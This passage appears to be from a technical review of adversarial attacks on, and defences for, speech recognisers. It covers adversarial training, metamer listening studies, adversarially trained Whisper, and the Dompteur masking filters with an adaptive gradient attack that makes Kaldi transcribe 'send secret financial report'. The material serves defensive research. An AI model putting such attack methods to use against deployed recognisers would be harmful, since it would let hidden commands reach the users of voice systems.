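Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the perturbation. The inner maximum is the untargeted search, and the outer minimum is an ordinary training step on the result. The search has to start again for every update because the weights have changed, so training with ten search steps takes about eleven times as much computation.

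For example, suppose the earlier classifier, which adds up 10,000 weak measurements to tell "yes" from "no", can also use one strong measurement, such as the hiss of the final "s". This measurement averages 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may shift every measurement by up to 0.06.

| Classifier relies on | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
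|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weak measurements | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One strong measurement | 97.7% | 97.4% |

Ordinary training favours the first classifier. Adversarial training favours the second, which is about two percentage points less accurate on unaltered clips. To fool the second classifier on a typical "yes", an attacker has to lower the strong measurement by 2, which removes most of the "s", a change that a person would also hear.

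But the formula does not account for human hearing. The model can rely on any cue that is large compared with ε, including one that people ignore, such as a click that happens to accompany every "yes" in the training data. The formula also addresses only excess sensitivity, so it does not require the model to reject noise that it already accepts as a word.

Research on image classifiers gives some support to the idea that robust training would make a speech model's errors sound more like speech. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an adversarial image for a normally trained network looks like a noisy version of the original, while one for an adversarially trained network tends to show visible features of the wrong class. The equivalent in speech would be a perturbation that starts to sound like "no" when it makes the model output "no".

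### Metamers of adversarially trained networks

Feather and colleagues tested sounds that a network treats as the same word. They adversarially trained their two word-recognition networks and made new metamers, which are synthetic sounds whose activations match a recording's at one stage of the network. Twenty people listened to the metamers from each design.

Adding perturbations to the waveform during training, the first approach tested, made the metamers easier to recognise in four of five cases. The exception was CochResNet50 trained with an L2 limit of 1. The same network improved with a limit of 0.5, so a larger perturbation during training is evidently not always better.

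Feather and colleagues then added the perturbations to the cochleagram, the simulated output of the inner ear. This training made the metamers more recognisable than either ordinary training or training with perturbed waveforms. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, the improvement over ordinary training was at least 0.84 in every case, compared with at least 0.33 in the four successful waveform cases. One possible reason is that perturbing the cochleagram directly can create changes that no waveform would produce, so the network has to tolerate a wider range of changes. They did not test this explanation.

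Random perturbations of the same size did not give the benefit. They barely raise the loss, so they give the network little to correct. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, found that training with background noise, echoes and changes of speed made four types of recogniser more resistant to attack. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because background noise can be far louder than an adversarial perturbation, and echoes and speed changes alter a recording in quite different ways. They also measured resistance to attacks, not whether people recognised metamers.

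Adversarial training may only make a network respond to smoother patterns, which would make its metamers less noisy without making the network more like a listener. Feather and colleagues tested this explanation with an image network. They added a smoothness penalty to the metamer search for a normally trained network, and people recognised the results more often, but less often than the metamers of an adversarially trained network. The researchers did not repeat the test with sound, where they found no obvious choice of penalty.

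Other networks also recognised the metamers of the adversarially trained sound networks more often. This suggests that the training removed some of the invariances specific to each network rather than replacing them with new ones. It did not remove them all, since many metamers from late stages remained unrecognisable.

The most resistant networks did not have the most recognisable metamers. Across 17 sound networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.63, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training, and there was no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained ones. For 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true value could be between about −0.1 and 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Feather and colleagues conclude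 that something about the training procedure helps, but not robustness itself.

### Brain responses to synthetic sounds

Feather and colleagues had also found that one could learn almost nothing about a network's metamers from how well it predicted activity in the auditory cortex. The choice of sounds may explain this. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard word recogniser with one adversarially trained on the cochleagram. The two networks were equally good at predicting brain scans of people listening to natural sounds, but their predictions were so similar that the scans could not have distinguished the networks.

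They therefore synthesised sounds for which the two networks' predictions were uncorrelated and each varied strongly from sound to sound. Some resembled speech, with bands like formants, while others were clouds of tones or noise. When six new people listened to them in a scanner, the adversarially trained network predicted their brain responses slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. A later version of the work, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026), reports that the adversarially trained network predicted responses better in every region tested.

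The objective treated both networks alike, but the easiest way to make them disagree was probably to exploit the standard network's excess sensitivity, so the collapse of its predictions of brain activity is not very surprising. The robustly trained network's result is more informative, because its predictions held up on such strange sounds even though nothing in the objective required them to be right. Still, a match with brain activity does not show which words, if any, people heard.

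### Adversarially trained versions of Whisper

For recognisers of whole sentences, recent work mostly reports error rates. In the English tests by Liao and colleagues, adversarial training prevented most of the errors from a basic waveform attack on Whisper-small and added about one percentage point to the word error rate on clean speech. They also tested the method on Mandarin, where they counted wrong characters instead of words:

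| Attack | No defence | Four kinds of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29% | 5.22–5.87% |
| Basic gradient search on the waveform | 69.01% | 14.86–17.39% |
| Gradient search designed to transfer | 80.36% | 31.26–40.39% |
| Search in speech features | 72.25% | 65.49–66.57% |

Here the adversarially trained models were more accurate than the undefended model even on clean speech. But they learned from the collection's training set, while the undefended model seems to have learned only from the smaller development set, so the result does not show that adversarial training preserves accuracy on clean speech.

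The last row of the table comes from the attack through a vocoder, which also defeated the trained models in English. Those recordings sounded like speech, but listeners heard the original sentence, not the words the models output.

The same listeners were not played the waveform perturbations that still caused errors after adversarial training. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Liao and colleagues made every perturbation for the undefended Whisper. To hear what an adversarially trained model is sensitive to, an experimenter would have to search for perturbations on that model, raise ε until the output changed, then play the perturbation alone to listeners and ask them to choose between the word the model output and another word. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a speech recogniser by late 2026.

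The results for image models may not carry over completely to speech. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust image models still make different errors from people, and may not use the same features unless explicitly trained to.

### Removing what people cannot hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accepted that adversarial inputs will always exist, since an attacker can replace a recording with a spoken command. They tried instead to make sure that people would at least hear the change.

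Their system, Dompteur, is a version of the Kaldi recogniser with two filters in front of its neural network. One removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which speech hardly needs. The other compares the level S of the sound at each time n and frequency k with the masking threshold H:

keep S(n,k) if S(n,k) > H(n,k) + Φ, otherwise set it to 0

With Φ at 0, this removes only sound below the estimated hearing threshold. With Φ at 12 dB and a threshold of 40 dB, it removes everything up to 52 dB, including some sound that people do hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered recordings of people reading newspaper sentences.

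The frequency filter alone lowered the word error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%. Some of this gain may be luck, since 5.55% was chosen as the best result on the test recordings from 36 combinations of limits, with three models trained for each. The masking filter then raised the error rate as Φ increased.

They also gave filtered speech to the original Kaldi, and its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. They take this as a sign that an ordinary recogniser relies on sound that people can't hear. The error rate may also have risen because Kaldi had not been trained on spectrograms with gaps. Dompteur, by contrast, handled unfiltered speech almost as well as filtered speech.

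### An attack that knows about the filters

Eisenhofer and colleagues adapted the attack of Schönherr and colleagues by passing its gradients through both filters, and they didn't limit the size of the perturbation. They took up to 2,000 steps to make the recogniser transcribe each of 50 recordings as "send secret financial report", and kept the quietest successful perturbation from four step sizes. The SNR here is the average over 16-millisecond segments, so noise in a quiet pause counts as much as noise during a word.

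| Recogniser | WER, unaltered speech | Successful attacks | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
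| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | — |

The paper's main result is that Dompteur makes perturbations 24.33 dB louder. This is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB, so it compares 37 successful attacks with only two. The row for Φ = 6 is more reliable because nearly all the attacks succeeded. Its perturbations were about 13 dB louder than masked ones on the original Kaldi, or roughly 22 times their energy.

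The failures at Φ = 14 must come from the search rather than from a lack of adversarial inputs, because without a size limit the search could in principle end at a recording of someone saying the target sentence. One likely reason is that the gradient is zero for every component the filter removes, so it doesn't indicate that making that component louder would help. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other recordings, targets or kinds of attack might succeed.

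For music, the filter made perturbations louder only at higher settings of Φ. With Φ at 0, they were slightly quieter than those from the unmasked attack on the original Kaldi, with an average SNR of 26.35 dB compared with 23.26 dB.

### Louder noise is still noise

For the listening test, Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 people recruited online to rate sound quality from 0 to 100. There were six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version for comparison. Differences between the versions explained about 76% of the variation in ratings.

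That number by itself is weak evidence about Dompteur, because the six versions included an untouched recording and one made to sound bad, and these two alone would produce a large effect. It is still very plausible that people easily notice the perturbations, at least at Φ = 12, where the added noise had far more energy than the speech. The two speech sets must have used the only two recordings on which that attack had succeeded.

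Nobody asked the listeners whether they heard "send secret financial report". Eisenhofer and colleagues say the ultimate goal is to force an attacker to change a recording so much that people hear the target words, but they leave this to future work. Their filters prevent a search from using inaudible sound, but an audible perturbation can still be a hiss, because the masking threshold depends on how loud a sound is and what surrounds it, not on whether a voice could have made it.

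### Slowly varying sound

Pizarro and colleagues chose a property that is a little closer to speech. A mouth moves slowly compared with the samples of a waveform, so they looked for the component y of the sound that changes least from one moment to the next:

minimise the average of (y(t + 1) − y(t))²

For each pair of neighbouring samples, they took the two values, their squares and their product, and chose y to be the weighted sum of these five numbers that varied most slowly. They required y to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise the slowest y would be a constant.

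This filter and a limit of about 7,000 Hz together made most attacks on the small digit recogniser fail, but those attacks did not take the filters into account. The Dompteur experiments suggest how an adaptive attack might handle the frequency limit. When Eisenhofer and colleagues kept only 300 to 5,000 Hz, without the masking filter, their attack moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies and still succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings. Its average SNR was 7.55 dB, almost the same as the 7.82 dB with an upper limit of 7,000 Hz.

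Pizarro and colleagues also tested their retrained recognisers with the filters switched off. The attacks worked about as well as on the original model, with word error rates of 10% to 13% against the attacker's text. The protection had therefore come from filtering each recording before recognition. Training on slowly varying sound had not made the networks less sensitive to fast changes.
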